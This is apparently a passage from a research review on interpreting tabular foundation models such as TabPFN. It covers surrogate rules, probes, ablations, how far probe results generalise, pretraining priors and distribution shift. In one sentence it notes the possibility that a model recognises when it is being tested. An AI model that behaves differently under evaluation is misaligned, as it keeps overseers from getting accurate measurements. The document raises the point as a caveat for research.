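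They report that the rules passed on 40 of the 49 datasets for TabPFN version 2 and on 43 for TabICLv2. On average, however, the vote is 5.0 points less accurate than TabPFN version 2 and 4.5 points less accurate than Mitra. Both gaps exceed the three-point limit, although the researchers mention this only for Mitra. The vote also fits worse as the number of classes grows. For TabPFN version 2, its average correlation with the model's probabilities falls from 0.93 with two classes to 0.80 with ten. No simple rule reproduced TabICLv2's regression predictions at all.

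To test whether TabPFN version 2 depends on the attention at layer 9, Biloš and colleagues replaced it with equal attention to every training row. Accuracy fell from 0.87 to 0.49, about the same as always predicting the most common class. This shows that the attention is necessary, but it doesn't test the fourth condition, which requires the predictions to survive when only the named parts remain. The experiment is also not very specific, because disabling the feed-forward step in any one layer caused a similar drop. The researchers therefore describe the attention at layer 9 as one part of a working circuit.

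They then applied each rule to the internal representations of all three models. The table gives each rule's accuracy, along with that of two other simple rules.

| Model | Unmodified | Attention vote | Class averages | Five nearest neighbours | Fitted linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN version 2 | 0.854 | 0.804 | 0.523 | 0.547 | 0.617 |
| Mitra | 0.860 | 0.815 | 0.769 | 0.789 | 0.776 |
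| TabICLv2 | 0.864 | 0.470 | 0.854 | 0.856 | 0.859 |

Using class averages with TabPFN version 2 lowers performance by 33 points, and using the vote with TabICLv2 lowers it by 40. These large drops are good evidence that the two networks organise information differently. They don't establish that TabICLv2 uses class averages, since nearest neighbours and a linear classifier do at least as well on the same representations.

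When applied to the raw features, voting among neighbours and comparing class averages are easy to tell apart from predictions alone, and a single query can be enough. Suppose a table has one feature, with red training points at 0 and 10 and a green one at 6. A query at 9 is closest to the red point at 10, so a vote dominated by the nearest neighbour predicts red. Comparing class averages predicts green, because 9 is closer to the green average of 6 than to the red average of 5.

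However, the three models apply their rules only after many layers of processing, and those layers can rearrange the points. If the layers move each query close to the training rows of one class and far from the others, the vote and the class averages will both pick that class. A plot can therefore rule out voting among neighbours in the raw features, but not voting in general. Nearest-neighbour prediction on the raw features doesn't fully describe TabPFN version 2. With one, three or five neighbours, it picks the same class as the model for only 78% to 81% of queries.

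The vote also leaves most of the computation unexplained, because it takes the attention weights as given. On average, distances between the raw features accounted for 22% of the variation in those weights, and distances between the layer 8 representations accounted for 48%. By that layer the network has combined features with labels, so it may be processing them jointly.

### Do the rules predict the failures?

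A surrogate rule is more useful if it predicts where a model will fail. Biloš and colleagues designed eight changes to the data and tested them on 24 datasets. They also trained XGBoost and an ordinary neural network from scratch on the altered training sets. All three models had an accuracy of about 0.88 on the original data. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points for five of the changes.

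| Change | TabPFN version 2 | TabICLv2 | Mitra | XGBoost | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip the labels of the most central rows | 3.7 | 3.3 | 2.8 | 4.8 | 2.8 |
| Replace each value with its rank in the column | 8.0 | 10.1 | 0.4 | 7.6 | 4.3 |
| Shrink the main directions of variation and enlarge the rest | 8.3 | 5.0 | 8.9 | 11.1 | 10.2 |
| Add noisy rows | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.7 |
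| Take the cube root of each value | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 4.8 |

The researchers expected the flipped labels to corrupt TabPFN version 2's vote, and the ranks to destroy the distances that TabICLv2's class averages depend on. Both changes hurt both models more than they hurt the ordinary network, so the researchers attribute the losses to the readouts.

The evidence for that attribution is weak. TabPFN version 2 and TabICLv2 have different surrogate rules but lost similar amounts from each of the two changes, and their confidence intervals for the ranks overlap widely. TabPFN version 2 and Mitra share a rule, but their losses from the ranks differ by almost eight points. Biloš and colleagues explain that this difference comes from Mitra's preprocessing, which first converts values to quantiles. XGBoost, which has neither readout, lost more than any of the three models from the flipped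 labels and almost as much as TabPFN version 2 from the ranks.

XGBoost's 7.6-point loss from the ranks suggests that the rank transformation changed more than distances. A decision tree only checks whether a value is above or below a threshold, so a change that preserves order should hardly affect it, which is why the cube roots did not hurt XGBoost. The rank transformation may have put training rows and queries on different scales. The loss may instead have come from how the researchers handled ties, since they broke them by row number and so gave equal values different ranks.

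Anyone could have found most of these failures without looking inside the models. Ranking the values, taking cube roots, adding noisy rows and rescaling the directions of variation require only the table. The flipped labels are a borderline case because the appendix describes two ways of choosing the central rows. One uses distances between training rows, which can be calculated from the table alone. The other counts neighbours in the layer 9 representations, which requires the weights.

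Biloš and colleagues also ran a test that normally requires the weights. They fitted a ridge regression and used gradients to move the training rows only in directions that the regression ignored. The regression's accuracy stayed the same by design, while TabPFN version 2's fell by 4.7 points on 29 datasets. A single linear rule on those features therefore cannot account for TabPFN version 2's outputs. The researchers used internal access to reach this conclusion, although it concerns only the outputs.

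The internal analysis gave the researchers a reason to try these changes before many others. But the resemblance to nearest neighbours in McCarter's plots could also have suggested flipping the labels of central points, and a user can check whether ranked data are safe for Mitra by ranking some data and running the model on them.

### Looking for quantities inside the layers

Other studies have looked inside tabular models for particular quantities, including some that never appear in a prediction. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* gave TabPFN version 2 a table with labels z = ab + c and trained a linear probe to recover the product ab from the activations. The probe worked well in the middle layers and worse near the end. Another probe could recover z at layer 5, but applying the model's own output step to each layer gave the right answer only from about layer 8. Plots of the fitted function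 could show that z depends on ab, but not that the model represents ab as a separate quantity in its intermediate layers.

The same study's results for regression coefficients are harder to interpret. Its probe could read the coefficients only within a single fit, for which the researchers combined all the tasks in one table and added a column identifying the pair of coefficients behind each row. They acknowledge that the probe may therefore have recognised which pair a row belonged to without reading the coefficients themselves. More generally, a probe can show that information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. This limitation applies equally to Akyürek and colleagues' evidence from hidden layers.

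*Mechanistic Evidence for Spectral Structures in Prior-Data Fitted Networks* examines seven networks, including TabPFN 2.5 and 3 and TabICLv2, on training sets drawn from sine waves. For each network, a single linear probe recovered the frequency across different training sets, with an R² of at least 0.95. In one of the study's small networks with random weights, a linear probe reached an R² of only 0.18, so pretraining had organised the information. A more flexible probe reached 0.99 even with random weights, so a powerful probe can easily find information that pretraining did not put there.

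The study also tested whether four of the networks use this information. In one experiment, the researchers transferred activations from one training set to another along only the 16 of 192 directions most closely related to frequency. On a scale where 1 means the prediction changes completely to match the other training set, the effect was 0.68, compared with 0.06 for 16 random directions. This is further evidence that the networks adapt their assumptions to D.

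The model's internal representations are less informative about its prior. The network in the transfer experiment had learned only from decision trees, whose outputs are step functions, yet it also represented frequency. A researcher who found a representation of frequency inside a model therefore could not conclude that its synthetic training tables contained waves.

### Heads, layers and attention

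In *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tried to locate the computation in particular attention heads. They studied the regression version of TabPFN 2.5, which has 18 layers, each with three heads that pass information between features. They disabled one head at a time on two synthetic problems, y = ab + c and the square of the sum of 50 features. The same one of the three heads mattered most on both problems. Its peak effect was 0.076 standard deviations on the first, about five times that of the other heads, and 0.074 on the second, about twice that of the others. The effect peaked in the first layer on the first, simpler problem and near the end of the network on the second. Gupta and colleagues tentatively attribute this shift to the complexity of the task and say that two datasets cannot establish a general pattern.

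Some of their other evidence is less informative than it looks. They ran the network on altered inputs, replaced all the activations at one layer with those from the original inputs, and recovered the original prediction almost completely at every layer. They take this as consistent with a highly distributed representation. But each later layer receives only the previous layer's output, so replacing all of that output must restore the prediction whatever the weights are.

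In the first layer, two attention heads focused on few features to about the same degree, yet disabling one had a clear effect and disabling the other had almost none. This matters for interpreting *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning* (2026), in which Hu and Ghelichi increased the number of features from 4 to 512 while only two carried information about the label. TabPFN's predictions remained accurate, and its attention still ranked the two informative features highest. The accuracy is direct evidence that the model tolerates irrelevant features. The attention pattern is consistent with the model doing this by attending to the informative features, but Hu and Ghelichi did not disable any attention to test that explanation.

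In *Is One Layer Enough?*, Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger (2026) studied six tabular models layer by layer and found that many layers do overlapping work. They note that later layers can compensate when an earlier one is removed. This complicates experiments such as those of Gupta and colleagues, because a small effect may mean either that a component does little or that another one took over. Balef and colleagues also trained a model that applies a single layer repeatedly. It performed about as well as a six-layer model while using only 20% of the parameters, so different networks again reached similar accuracy.

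Two of these studies also seem to disagree about when TabPFN version 2 forms its prediction. Biloš and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the activations at each layer, and its average accuracy rose from 0.47 at layer 8 to 0.78 at layer 9. Balef and colleagues gave each layer its own decoder, trained on synthetic tables, and obtained good predictions from early layers in all six models. The studies used different datasets and different methods of reading the activations, and a decoder trained for a layer may be able to use information that a logistic regression can't. The layer at which the prediction forms therefore depends on the method used to read it. *When Does Depth Help?* (2026) extends the layer-by-layer approach to TabPFN-3.

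### More than one internal explanation

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether access to a network's internals is enough to single out one explanation. They used networks so small that they could check every candidate explanation. One of them, with two hidden layers of three units, computes exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs a and b is 1. There are several ways to compute XOR, such as checking that a or b is 1 and that they are not both 1, or checking separately whether only a is 1 and whether only b is 1. These methods always give the same answer but use different intermediate values.

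Méloux and colleagues followed the two usual strategies of mechanistic interpretability. In the first, they looked for a part of the network that reproduces the whole network's outputs, then interpreted its units as logic gates. They found many parts that did this perfectly, and each had several valid interpretations. In the second, they started with a candidate algorithm and looked for units that correspond to its intermediate values. To test a match, they replaced the units' activations with those from another input and checked that the output changed as it would in the algorithm. They tried two incompatible algorithms, and each passed perfectly in several places in the network.

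A network with two binary inputs is an extreme case. Each hidden unit takes at most four values, so many interpretations fit, and a larger problem might exclude more of them. Still, mechanistic evidence can also fit more than one interpretation. Barez and colleagues note two related problems: a mechanistic explanation may capture one pathway and miss others that contribute to the same behaviour, and finding a mechanism does not guarantee control over it. Gupta and colleagues encountered the second problem when they tried to steer TabPFN 2.5 by adding a fixed direction to its activations, which gave almost no improvement on new samples.

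One response, which Méloux and colleagues discuss, is to accept several explanations and judge them by whether they help to predict or change the model's behaviour. By that standard, the vote and the class averages have had mixed success, since they correctly suggested that certain changes would do damage, but not which model they would damage more. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) instead proposes a criterion for when two interpretations count as equivalent, so that not every difference counts as a conflict.

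Biloš and colleagues say that their rules "are not claims about internal computation" but simple descriptions that reproduce input–output behaviour. This is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that TabPFN version 2 and TabICLv2 reach the same accuracy with different algorithms. The experiments with swapped rules suggest that the networks arrange information differently, but they don't show that voting and class averages correctly describe what the networks do.

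Mechanistic claims are better supported when they are narrow. He and colleagues trained 30 recurrent networks to track the parity of a sequence of zeros and ones, and all 30 reached 100% accuracy. They then looked for the smallest set of hidden units that carries the parity, by replacing the units' activations with those from another sequence and checking whether the output changed to match that sequence. The set had two units in 10 networks, three units in 19 and four units in one.

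They confirmed 220 of 223 claims about internal circuits in seven language models with a limited number of such interventions. A typical claim was that some set of at most k components is enough to carry a piece of information. Such a claim can be true even if several sets are each enough. The corresponding claim about TabPFN version 2 would be that the vote at layer 9 is enough to come within three points of the model's accuracy, but on average the gap is larger.

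## How far do conclusions from chosen training sets extend?

Claims about fitted functions need limits as much as claims about circuits do. A few dozen plotted curves alone don't support conclusions about untried training sets, abilities the model lacks, or the reason for an odd curve, although researchers usually want to draw such conclusions.

### From tested to untested training sets

Suppose a researcher draws 300 training sets at random, checks each fitted function for a particular failure, and finds none. If the model fails on a share p of such training sets, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent draws is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

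(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Medical researchers apply the same formula to side effects that never occurred in a trial, as *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* explains. If none of 300 probes fails, the bound is 1%, and a single failure would raise it to about 1.6%. For ten probes with no failures, the exact formula gives 26%. With TabPFN, a researcher can often run 3,000 probes, which lowers the bound to 0.1% if none fails.

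Here n is the number of training sets. Three hundred queries thoroughly test the function fitted to a single training set D, but they provide only one probe's worth of evidence about other training sets.

The bound also applies only to the average failure rate over the distribution the researcher sampled. If 1% of the sampled training sets contain an extreme outlier, a model could fail on every one of those and still have a 5% chance of passing all 300 probes. A user's tables may contain outliers far more often. If no training set is more than c times as likely in the user's work as under the researcher's sampling rule, the user's failure rate is at most c times the researcher's. With c = 10, passing all 300 probes supports only a bound of 10% on the user's failure rate. If the user has tables that the sampling rule could never produce, the probes give no bound on that rate.

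Hand-picked training sets give no bound either, however many there are, because the formula requires random draws. Any feasible number of probes can also miss behaviour tied to a rare cue. Barez and colleagues raise the further complication that a model may recognise when it is being tested.

It is easy to leave the sampled distribution without noticing by changing the table size. Schnurr, Sarnthein and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting Linear-Time Architectures for Tabular In-Context Learning*, pretrained networks of equal size on the first TabPFN's synthetic prior, with at most 1,000 rows per table. One network, DeltaNet, reads the rows in order and compresses them into a memory of fixed size. On 30 real datasets cut to 1,000 rows or fewer, its average ROC-AUC was 0.886, close to the 0.890 of a network with ordinary attention. But on synthetic tables more than two to four times the pretraining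 length, DeltaNet became less accurate as rows were added, while the network with ordinary attention remained stable. On five real datasets with 71,518 to 150,000 rows, DeltaNet averaged 0.861 and the network with ordinary attention averaged 0.879.

No number of probes with 1,000 rows would have revealed this failure. TabPFN may well avoid this problem because its attention doesn't depend on row order, but a bound from small tables still doesn't apply to large ones.

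### From a missing ability to its absence

McCarter tried three training sets with version 1 and found no periodic patterns. The same formula applies to successes, so even if McCarter had drawn the three sets at random, three failures would be compatible with a success rate of up to 63%.

More probes would help only if the test can detect the ability. When a clinical trial reports no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. Cherep, Singh and Maes draw a similar lesson from research on animal intelligence, citing the ethologist Frans de Waal's warning that differences in results often come from differences in method. For a tabular model, there are at least four other explanations to check.

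The training set may contain too few examples. Two cycles of red and green points are consistent with a periodic rule, but also with an isolated bump or noisy labels. A researcher can check by giving the same D to a learner that can certainly learn periodic rules, such as a Gaussian process with a periodic kernel. If that learner also fails, the null result is not evidence about TabPFN. The known-answer control on kernel scores uses the same reasoning.

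A model may also fail because of the format of the data. Suppose the colours repeat every two units along the line. Adding a second column with each point's position within its cycle would turn the pattern into a simple threshold. If TabPFN succeeds with that column and fails without it, it can use a cycle but doesn't find one by itself, which is a narrower weakness than having no concept of repetition. For a language model, the format includes the wording of the prompt and the number of decimal places.

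The wrapper can hide an ability the model has or add one it lacks. Version 1 produced sensible class regions only with averaging, and the fingerprint features probably made version 2's curves rougher, so a null result should be checked both with and without these settings.

Finally, a null result applies to one version, and later versions may have an ability that version 1 lacked.

Even when a failure survives all four checks, the weights may still be useful for the task. Schnurr and colleagues froze DeltaNet's weights and used gradient descent to adjust only its memory of the training set. Its average ROC-AUC on the five large datasets rose from 0.861 to 0.890, above that of ordinary attention. Part of this gain comes from the additional optimisation on the training labels, so that part isn't an ability the network already had. But the result shows that the fixed-size memory was large enough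 and that the problem was how DeltaNet filled it. With black-box access, a researcher can establish that a model does not do something under stated conditions, but showing that it cannot usually requires an argument from the architecture, such as the one showing that version 1 must ignore equal copying of every row.

### From a behaviour to its cause

McCarter left open whether the odd effect of copying only the red point came from the pretraining data, the architecture or the training. The wrapper could also have caused it. Testing each possible cause requires a comparison that changes only that one.

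| Possible cause | What to change | What to keep | Evidence for this cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrapper | Switch it off | Weights, training set and queries | The behaviour disappears |
| Architecture | Replace the trained weights with random ones | Architecture and wrapper | The behaviour is still there |
| Synthetic prior | Pretrain on different tables | Architecture, training settings and wrapper | The behaviour changes by more than it does between seeds |
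| Chance in training | Pretrain again with other random seeds | Everything else | The behaviour varies between runs |

If an untrained copy of a model shows a behaviour, pretraining was not necessary for it. If the copy doesn't show it, the architecture may still be responsible, because some effects of an architecture appear only after training. For example, Schnurr and colleagues traced part of DeltaNet's failure on long tables to learned settings that control how strongly each new row alters the memory. These settings had adapted to tables of at most 1,000 rows, and an untrained copy doesn't have them. The researchers could link the failure to the architecture because they had pretrained several architectures on the same prior with the same budget.

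Untrained copies are still a useful check on claims about learning. In *Shaping the Prior*, Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues (2026) fitted linear classifiers to the activations of small tabular networks. On a breast cancer dataset, the classifiers were 98% accurate at every layer of a network with random weights, about as accurate as for the pretrained networks. High accuracy on that dataset is therefore no evidence that a network has learned anything. Pretraining did matter on the Segment dataset, where final-layer accuracy was 83% for their best-known configuration, which uses every component of their prior, and 55% for random weights.

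### One architecture, several priors

Comparing released models cannot isolate the effect of the prior. Zhao and colleagues point out that isolating it would require training the same architecture on each generator.

Türkmen, Kaya and colleagues (2026) did this on a small scale in *Towards Evaluating Data Priors for Tabular Foundation Models*. They used a six-layer nanoTabPFN, a compact reimplementation of TabPFN, and pretrained a separate network on each of 11 data sources, nine synthetic and two built from real tables. Every source supplied 250,000 tables with up to 512 rows and 16 features, and they kept the training settings the same throughout. They then tested the networks on 16 real classification datasets. The table shows seven of the sources.

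| Source of pretraining tables | Average ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| TICL (neural networks and Gaussian processes) | 0.866 |
| TabICL (mixture of causal models) | 0.865 |
| TabPFN version 1 (mixture) | 0.857 |
| TabForestPFN (tree-based) | 0.855 |
| TabForestPFN (nearest neighbours) | 0.846 |
| Real tables, randomly chosen label column | 0.844 |
| Real tables, original label column | 0.781 |

The nine synthetic priors all fall between 0.833 and 0.866. The choice of label column in the real tables had the largest effect, changing the average by 0.063, almost twice the range of the synthetic priors. Türkmen and colleagues suggest that random label columns help because they turn one table into many different prediction problems. Consistent with this, Ma, Shaheen and colleagues (2025) found in *Generalization Can Emerge in Tabular Foundation Models From a Single Table* that pretraining on one real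 table can transfer well to varied benchmarks. If a network pretrained that way showed the same odd curve as TabPFN, the details of TabPFN's synthetic prior would be an unlikely cause.

Türkmen and colleagues also compared the sources by simple statistics, such as class balance and the correlation between features. Tables from the nearest-neighbour prior were among the least similar to the real ones, but the network pretrained on them did slightly better than either network pretrained on real tables. Inspecting a prior's tables is therefore a poor way to predict how well a network trained on them will perform.

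Bouadi and colleagues made a similar comparison, also with nanoTabPFN, and found much larger differences. Average ROC-AUC on 21 datasets was 0.576 with the first TabPFN's prior, 0.636 with the first TabICL's, 0.791 with TabICLv2's, and 0.834 with the best variant of their own prior, which combines several kinds of function within one table. They conclude that the prior is one of the main factors determining a model's quality.

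The two studies are hard to reconcile unless the amount of training matters a great deal. A score of 0.576 is barely above chance, while Türkmen and colleagues obtained 0.857 and 0.852 with two versions of the TabPFN prior. Their networks saw 250,000 tables each, whereas those of Bouadi and colleagues saw 40,000. The test datasets, table sizes and implementations of the prior also differed. But the low scores may reflect how slowly a small network learns from the older priors more than what it would eventually learn from them. Holding the training fixed is therefore not enough to compare priors, because their ranking may depend on where training stops.

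*SOMTab* (2026) changes the prior and the architecture separately. It compares three priors on the same network, then keeps the best prior and replaces the network's final attention stage with another design, which lowers accuracy. The comparison uses 15 datasets on which SOMTab had done relatively badly against TabICLv2, so the effect sizes may not be typical.

All these studies measure accuracy, whereas McCarter's questions concern the shape of fitted functions. Researchers could use the same networks to study those questions. If version 1 drifts towards 0.5 on alternating labels because its synthetic functions rarely oscillate, a copy pretrained on many waves should follow the alternation, and one pretrained only on smooth functions should not. Türkmen and colleagues have released their code and ran their experiments on an ordinary RTX 2080 Ti graphics card, so this experiment would take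 little work or computing power.

### Chance in training

Türkmen and colleagues report no repeat runs with other random seeds. Their three best priors are within 0.002 of one another, and the results don't show whether a second run would rank them in the same order. The 0.063 difference between the two uses of real tables is less likely to be due to chance, but estimating how much less likely would require repeat runs.

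Most measurements of this kind of variation come from language models. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes retraining with other seeds as the control condition, because retraining shows how much results differ when nothing of interest has changed. In that project, the variation between training runs was about twice the usual error bar for a finite test set.

Fixing the order of the training data doesn't remove the variation between training runs. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained five small language models in each of three conditions. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied and 0.0082 when both did. Either source alone produced nearly as much variation as both together. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) also found that benchmark accuracy varied greatly across models that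 differed only in their initial weights.

Some effects are more stable than others. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), the effect of an initial stage of synthetic training kept the same direction across three seeds in every category of downstream task, but its effect on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points. A researcher therefore has to check the particular behaviour of interest, because stable average accuracy doesn't guarantee that the wiggles in a curve are stable too.

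If five networks pretrained with different random seeds all show a behaviour, then at least 55% of training runs would show it, with 95% confidence (0.05^(1/5) ≈ 0.55). This bound is modest, but it is enough to rule out a rare accident of one checkpoint. The networks of Schnurr and colleagues have 12.5 million parameters, about half as many as TabPFN version 1. Each took one to two days to train on a single graphics card, so a university group could train five.

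### A test on shifted data

Real data can show how far conclusions from small training sets extend. In *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (July 2026), Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues tested nine models on queries from a different population than the training set. They used four versions of TabPFN (2, 2.5, 2.6 and 3), both versions of TabICL, Mitra, LimiX and Google's TabFM, all with default settings. The three datasets come from TableShift, a benchmark for such changes in population.

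| Dataset | Prediction | What differs | Training rows | Test rows, same population | Test rows, other population |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | Repayment of a home-equity credit line | Label distribution | 2,220 | 278 | 6,914 |
| Childhood Lead | Raised blood lead | Household poverty | 11,807 | 1,476 | 11,466 |
| Voting | Voter turnout | US region | 37,548 | 4,694 | 23,103 |

The researchers measured the loss in ROC-AUC from the first test set to the second, repeating each run with five seeds. They report losses from 0.003 to 0.060. Childhood Lead had the largest losses and Voting the smallest, although Voting has no results for TabFM and LimiX because of the compute they require. Mitra lost the most on HELOC.

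Loza and colleagues conclude that every model does worse under shift, but in their own comparison by type of pretraining, some models did slightly better on the other population. The HELOC results are also imprecise. With 278 test rows, an ROC-AUC of about 0.72 has a standard error of at least 0.03, half the largest performance loss in the study. Running five seeds doesn't reduce that error if the test rows stay the same.

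Their finding that pretraining on real data gives no protection also rests partly on mislabeled models. They put TabFM in the real-data group although they describe its pretraining tables as synthetic, and they include all four TabPFN versions although version 2 learned from synthetic tables. Even with correct labels, the comparison could not isolate the effect of pretraining data, because the nine models differ in architecture, wrapper and prior at once.

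Small synthetic probes would have shown that losses were likely, but not how large they would be or which dataset would have the largest. A general loss is unsurprising because the usual priors draw the training set and the queries from the same process, as *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) points out. A researcher could have moved queries away from the training points and watched the predictions go wrong.

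The size of the loss depends on how the two populations differ, which probing the model cannot reveal. Knowing the type of shift is not enough to predict the loss either. The shift in HELOC is described as "label shift", but ROC-AUC is the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, so changing only the proportions of the two classes should not affect it. A synthetic probe that changed only those proportions would have predicted no loss. Any real loss on HELOC must come from changes in the features within each class.

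Comparing the data directly looks more promising. *TabMF* (2026) uses tabular models to turn whole datasets into vectors, then measures the distance between the vectors for the original and shifted data. Across nine TableShift tasks, this distance had a rank correlation of 0.933 with the published loss of accuracy. Nine tasks is a small sample, but the result suggests that much of the variation in accuracy loss between tasks can be predicted from the data, without probing the model a user plans to apply.

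Probes might do better at predicting which models lose most on a given dataset. To test this, researchers could give all nine models the same synthetic training sets, shift the queries by increasing amounts, and compare the ranking of losses with the ranking on real data. Success on synthetic shifts would still need confirmation. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues tested Drift-Resilient TabPFN, a version of TabPFN pretrained on synthetic tables that change over time, on 14 datasets with various kinds of shift. The shift remained harmful on every dataset where it had been harmful before, and the specially pretrained model did measurably worse on three datasets.

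## Where is this kind of probing most useful, and where are the weights needed?

Synthetic probes have helped explain why one of two models does better on some tables than on others, which is useful to someone choosing between them. Nobody has yet tested whether the probes can rank models when the population changes.

### Choosing between models

Herre, Tschalzev and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features*, compared TabICLv2 with TabPFN 2.6 on the 51 datasets of TabArena, a public benchmark. For each dataset, they tried to predict which model would do better from summary statistics of the table, using the results on the other 50 datasets as a guide. With 277 statistics, they were right 45% of the time, compared with 51% for always naming the more frequent winner. With a single statistic, how well one feature typically predicts another,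 they were right 76% of the time. That figure is probably optimistic, because they chose the statistic using all 51 datasets.

On benchmark datasets, TabICLv2 tended to do better than TabPFN 2.6 when features were redundant. Herre and colleagues then built training sets with three informative features and a growing number of irrelevant, independent columns. The extra columns hurt TabICLv2 more than TabPFN 2.6. When they kept the total at 768 columns and gradually turned the irrelevant ones into near-duplicates, most of the gap closed. The benchmark datasets differ in many ways at once, but the built training sets let the researchers tie the pattern to one property. Someone with hundreds of unrelated measurements, few of which matter, now has a reason to try TabPFN 2.6 first.

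### Checking a new version

A fixed collection of training sets and queries can also serve as a regression test, in the software sense. The user runs it on the old and new versions of the model and looks at the curves that changed.

A fault in TabOmics, a small tabular model for molecular data (López-García, Bote-Curiel and colleagues, 2026), shows what such a test could catch. The network standardises every feature before using it, so if a feature is 1 in one training row out of 1,000 and 0 in the rest, that 1 becomes about 32. Values beyond 10 had been rare in pretraining, and the first benchmark run went wrong on tables that contained them. The model now cuts off standardised values at 10. In the latest version, raising the limit back to 100 changes the mean ROC-AUC over 46 tasks only from 0.9406 to 0.9405, so the average would not reveal a problem with rare values, whereas a training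 set with one rare value tests for it directly.

Users can also find ideas for probes in release notes. Prior Labs states that TabPFN 3.5 encodes each value's rank and also passes the value through sine and cosine functions with learned frequencies. Taking the logarithm of a skewed column leaves the rank terms unchanged but alters the sine and cosine terms. A user who stores such a column sometimes raw and sometimes as logarithms could run both forms through versions 3 and 3.5 and compare the results. A changed curve is not necessarily an error, and part of the change may be due to chance in training.

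### Models behind an interface

Prior Labs offers two variants of version 3.5, Plus and Thinking, through its online interface. Plus reads text columns directly and includes proprietary optimisations, while Thinking uses extra computation for each prediction. Customers can choose D and x but cannot remove the hidden steps, so conclusions from their probing apply to the whole service. They should also send the same table several times to see how much the results vary, because they cannot distinguish smaller differences from that variation.

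Information about pretraining is often missing too. Zhao and colleagues could not reconstruct the table generator of Google's TabFM from its published description. Tests of coherence need no such information. For any two unknown quantities a and b, probability theory requires

p(a) p(b | a) = p(b) p(a | b)

A user can get all four terms by asking a model to predict one column with and without the other. Zhao and colleagues cite Klötergens and colleagues, who found that the tabular models they evaluated violate consistency conditions of this kind.

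### Oddities for mechanistic work to explain

A probe can find a failure without being able to identify its cause. *TabPFN-Wide* (2025) continued the pretraining of TabPFN version 2 to handle tables with very many features. López-García and colleagues tested the resulting model on synthetic tables with 50 training samples, in which three to seven features were informative and the other features were noise. The model's mean ROC-AUC fell from 0.781 with 200 features to 0.691 with 5,000 and 0.484, no better than chance, with 30,000. TabOmics still reached at least 0.636 at the largest feature counts.

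Even with 30,000 features, the attention inside TabPFN-Wide ranked the informative ones above the noise about as well as the attention in TabOmics did. The network therefore seems to find the right features but fail to use them. A researcher can tell when the failure begins from the predictions alone, but would have to intervene on the layers to find where the information gets lost.

### Methods that need many refits

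Some standard explanation methods require refitting a model repeatedly, which is impractical if each fit takes hours. Rundel, Kobialka and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Interpretable Machine Learning for TabPFN* that these methods are practical with TabPFN, since a refit is one forward pass.

The simplest, leave-one-covariate-out, removes feature j from both the training set and the queries and measures the increase in error:

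LOCO_j = error(without j) − error(with all features)

Scoring ten features takes only 11 forward passes. Each feature's score measures the information that no other feature supplies, so two genes with nearly identical activity can both score close to zero even if the prediction depends on the information they share.

Shapley values deal with such overlaps by averaging over all subsets S of the other features. If v(S) is the prediction from the features in S and p is the number of features, then

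φ_j = Σ_S [ |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p! ] · [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

Six features have 64 subsets. For each subset, the usual software keeps the model fitted to all six features and fills in the absent ones with values from other rows, as if the features were independent. Rundel and colleagues instead delete the absent columns and run TabPFN again. When there are as many queries as training rows, this takes less computation than filling in two or more values per subset.

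On three datasets with six features each, refitting almost always came closer than filling in to the exact Shapley values for the same amount of computation. But the exact values here are defined by refits, so filling in could not be expected to reach them when features are correlated. Filling in describes a single fitted function, whereas refitting describes how the function generator responds when a feature is missing from D.

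The same approach works for rows. Leaving out each training example once takes one pass per example. Data Shapley, which averages an example's contribution over many subsets of the training set, takes far more computation. Rundel and colleagues used 9,216 passes to value 3,072 examples and kept the best 512. Compared with 512 random examples, the selected ones raised ROC-AUC by 0.6, 1.5 and 3.3 percentage points on three datasets. Rundel and colleagues had picked these datasets because earlier work suggested that choosing examples would help there.

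Later tools build on this. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) either runs TabPFN separately on each subset of features or keeps the whole table and marks the absent features as missing. *ShaplEIG* (2026) uses column removal with TabPFN 2.5 to measure how much a feature affects overall accuracy. *VIP-COP* (2026) searches for the best rows and columns to include in D.

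### Finding the limits of TabPFN version 2

Predictions and internal features can also be more informative together than apart. *A Closer Look at TabPFN v2* (Ye, Liu and Chao, 2025) started with predictions on 300 datasets. It excluded 12 with more than ten classes and 27 that the developers had used to select the checkpoint. TabPFN v2 was the best of 27 methods on 25% of the remaining 261 datasets, compared with 14% for ModernNCA, a neural network based on neighbours.

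Version 2 ranked behind some other methods on larger tables. On 18 datasets with at least 2,000 features, its average rank was 3.36, compared with 2.27 for logistic regression. On 18 datasets with more than a million cells, its average rank was 3.97, compared with 1.89 for CatBoost's boosted trees.

Ye and colleagues then extracted the network's representation of each row. The representations of training rows and queries are not comparable, because a training row enters the network with its own label. They therefore split the training set into ten parts and passed each part through the network as queries, with the other nine as D. On 29 ordinary classification datasets, a logistic regression on the final-layer features had an average rank of 2.45, better than the 3.12 of the network's own predictions. This suggests that the features already separate the classes well on such tables.

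That suggested a way to use version 2 on long tables. Ye and colleagues gave it 10,000 rows as D, extracted features for all the other rows, and trained a logistic regression on those features. For wide tables, they ran the network on four random subsets of the columns and combined the predictions. Both methods clearly improved on plain version 2 without changing its weights. Much of the weakness therefore depends on how much data enters a single pass.

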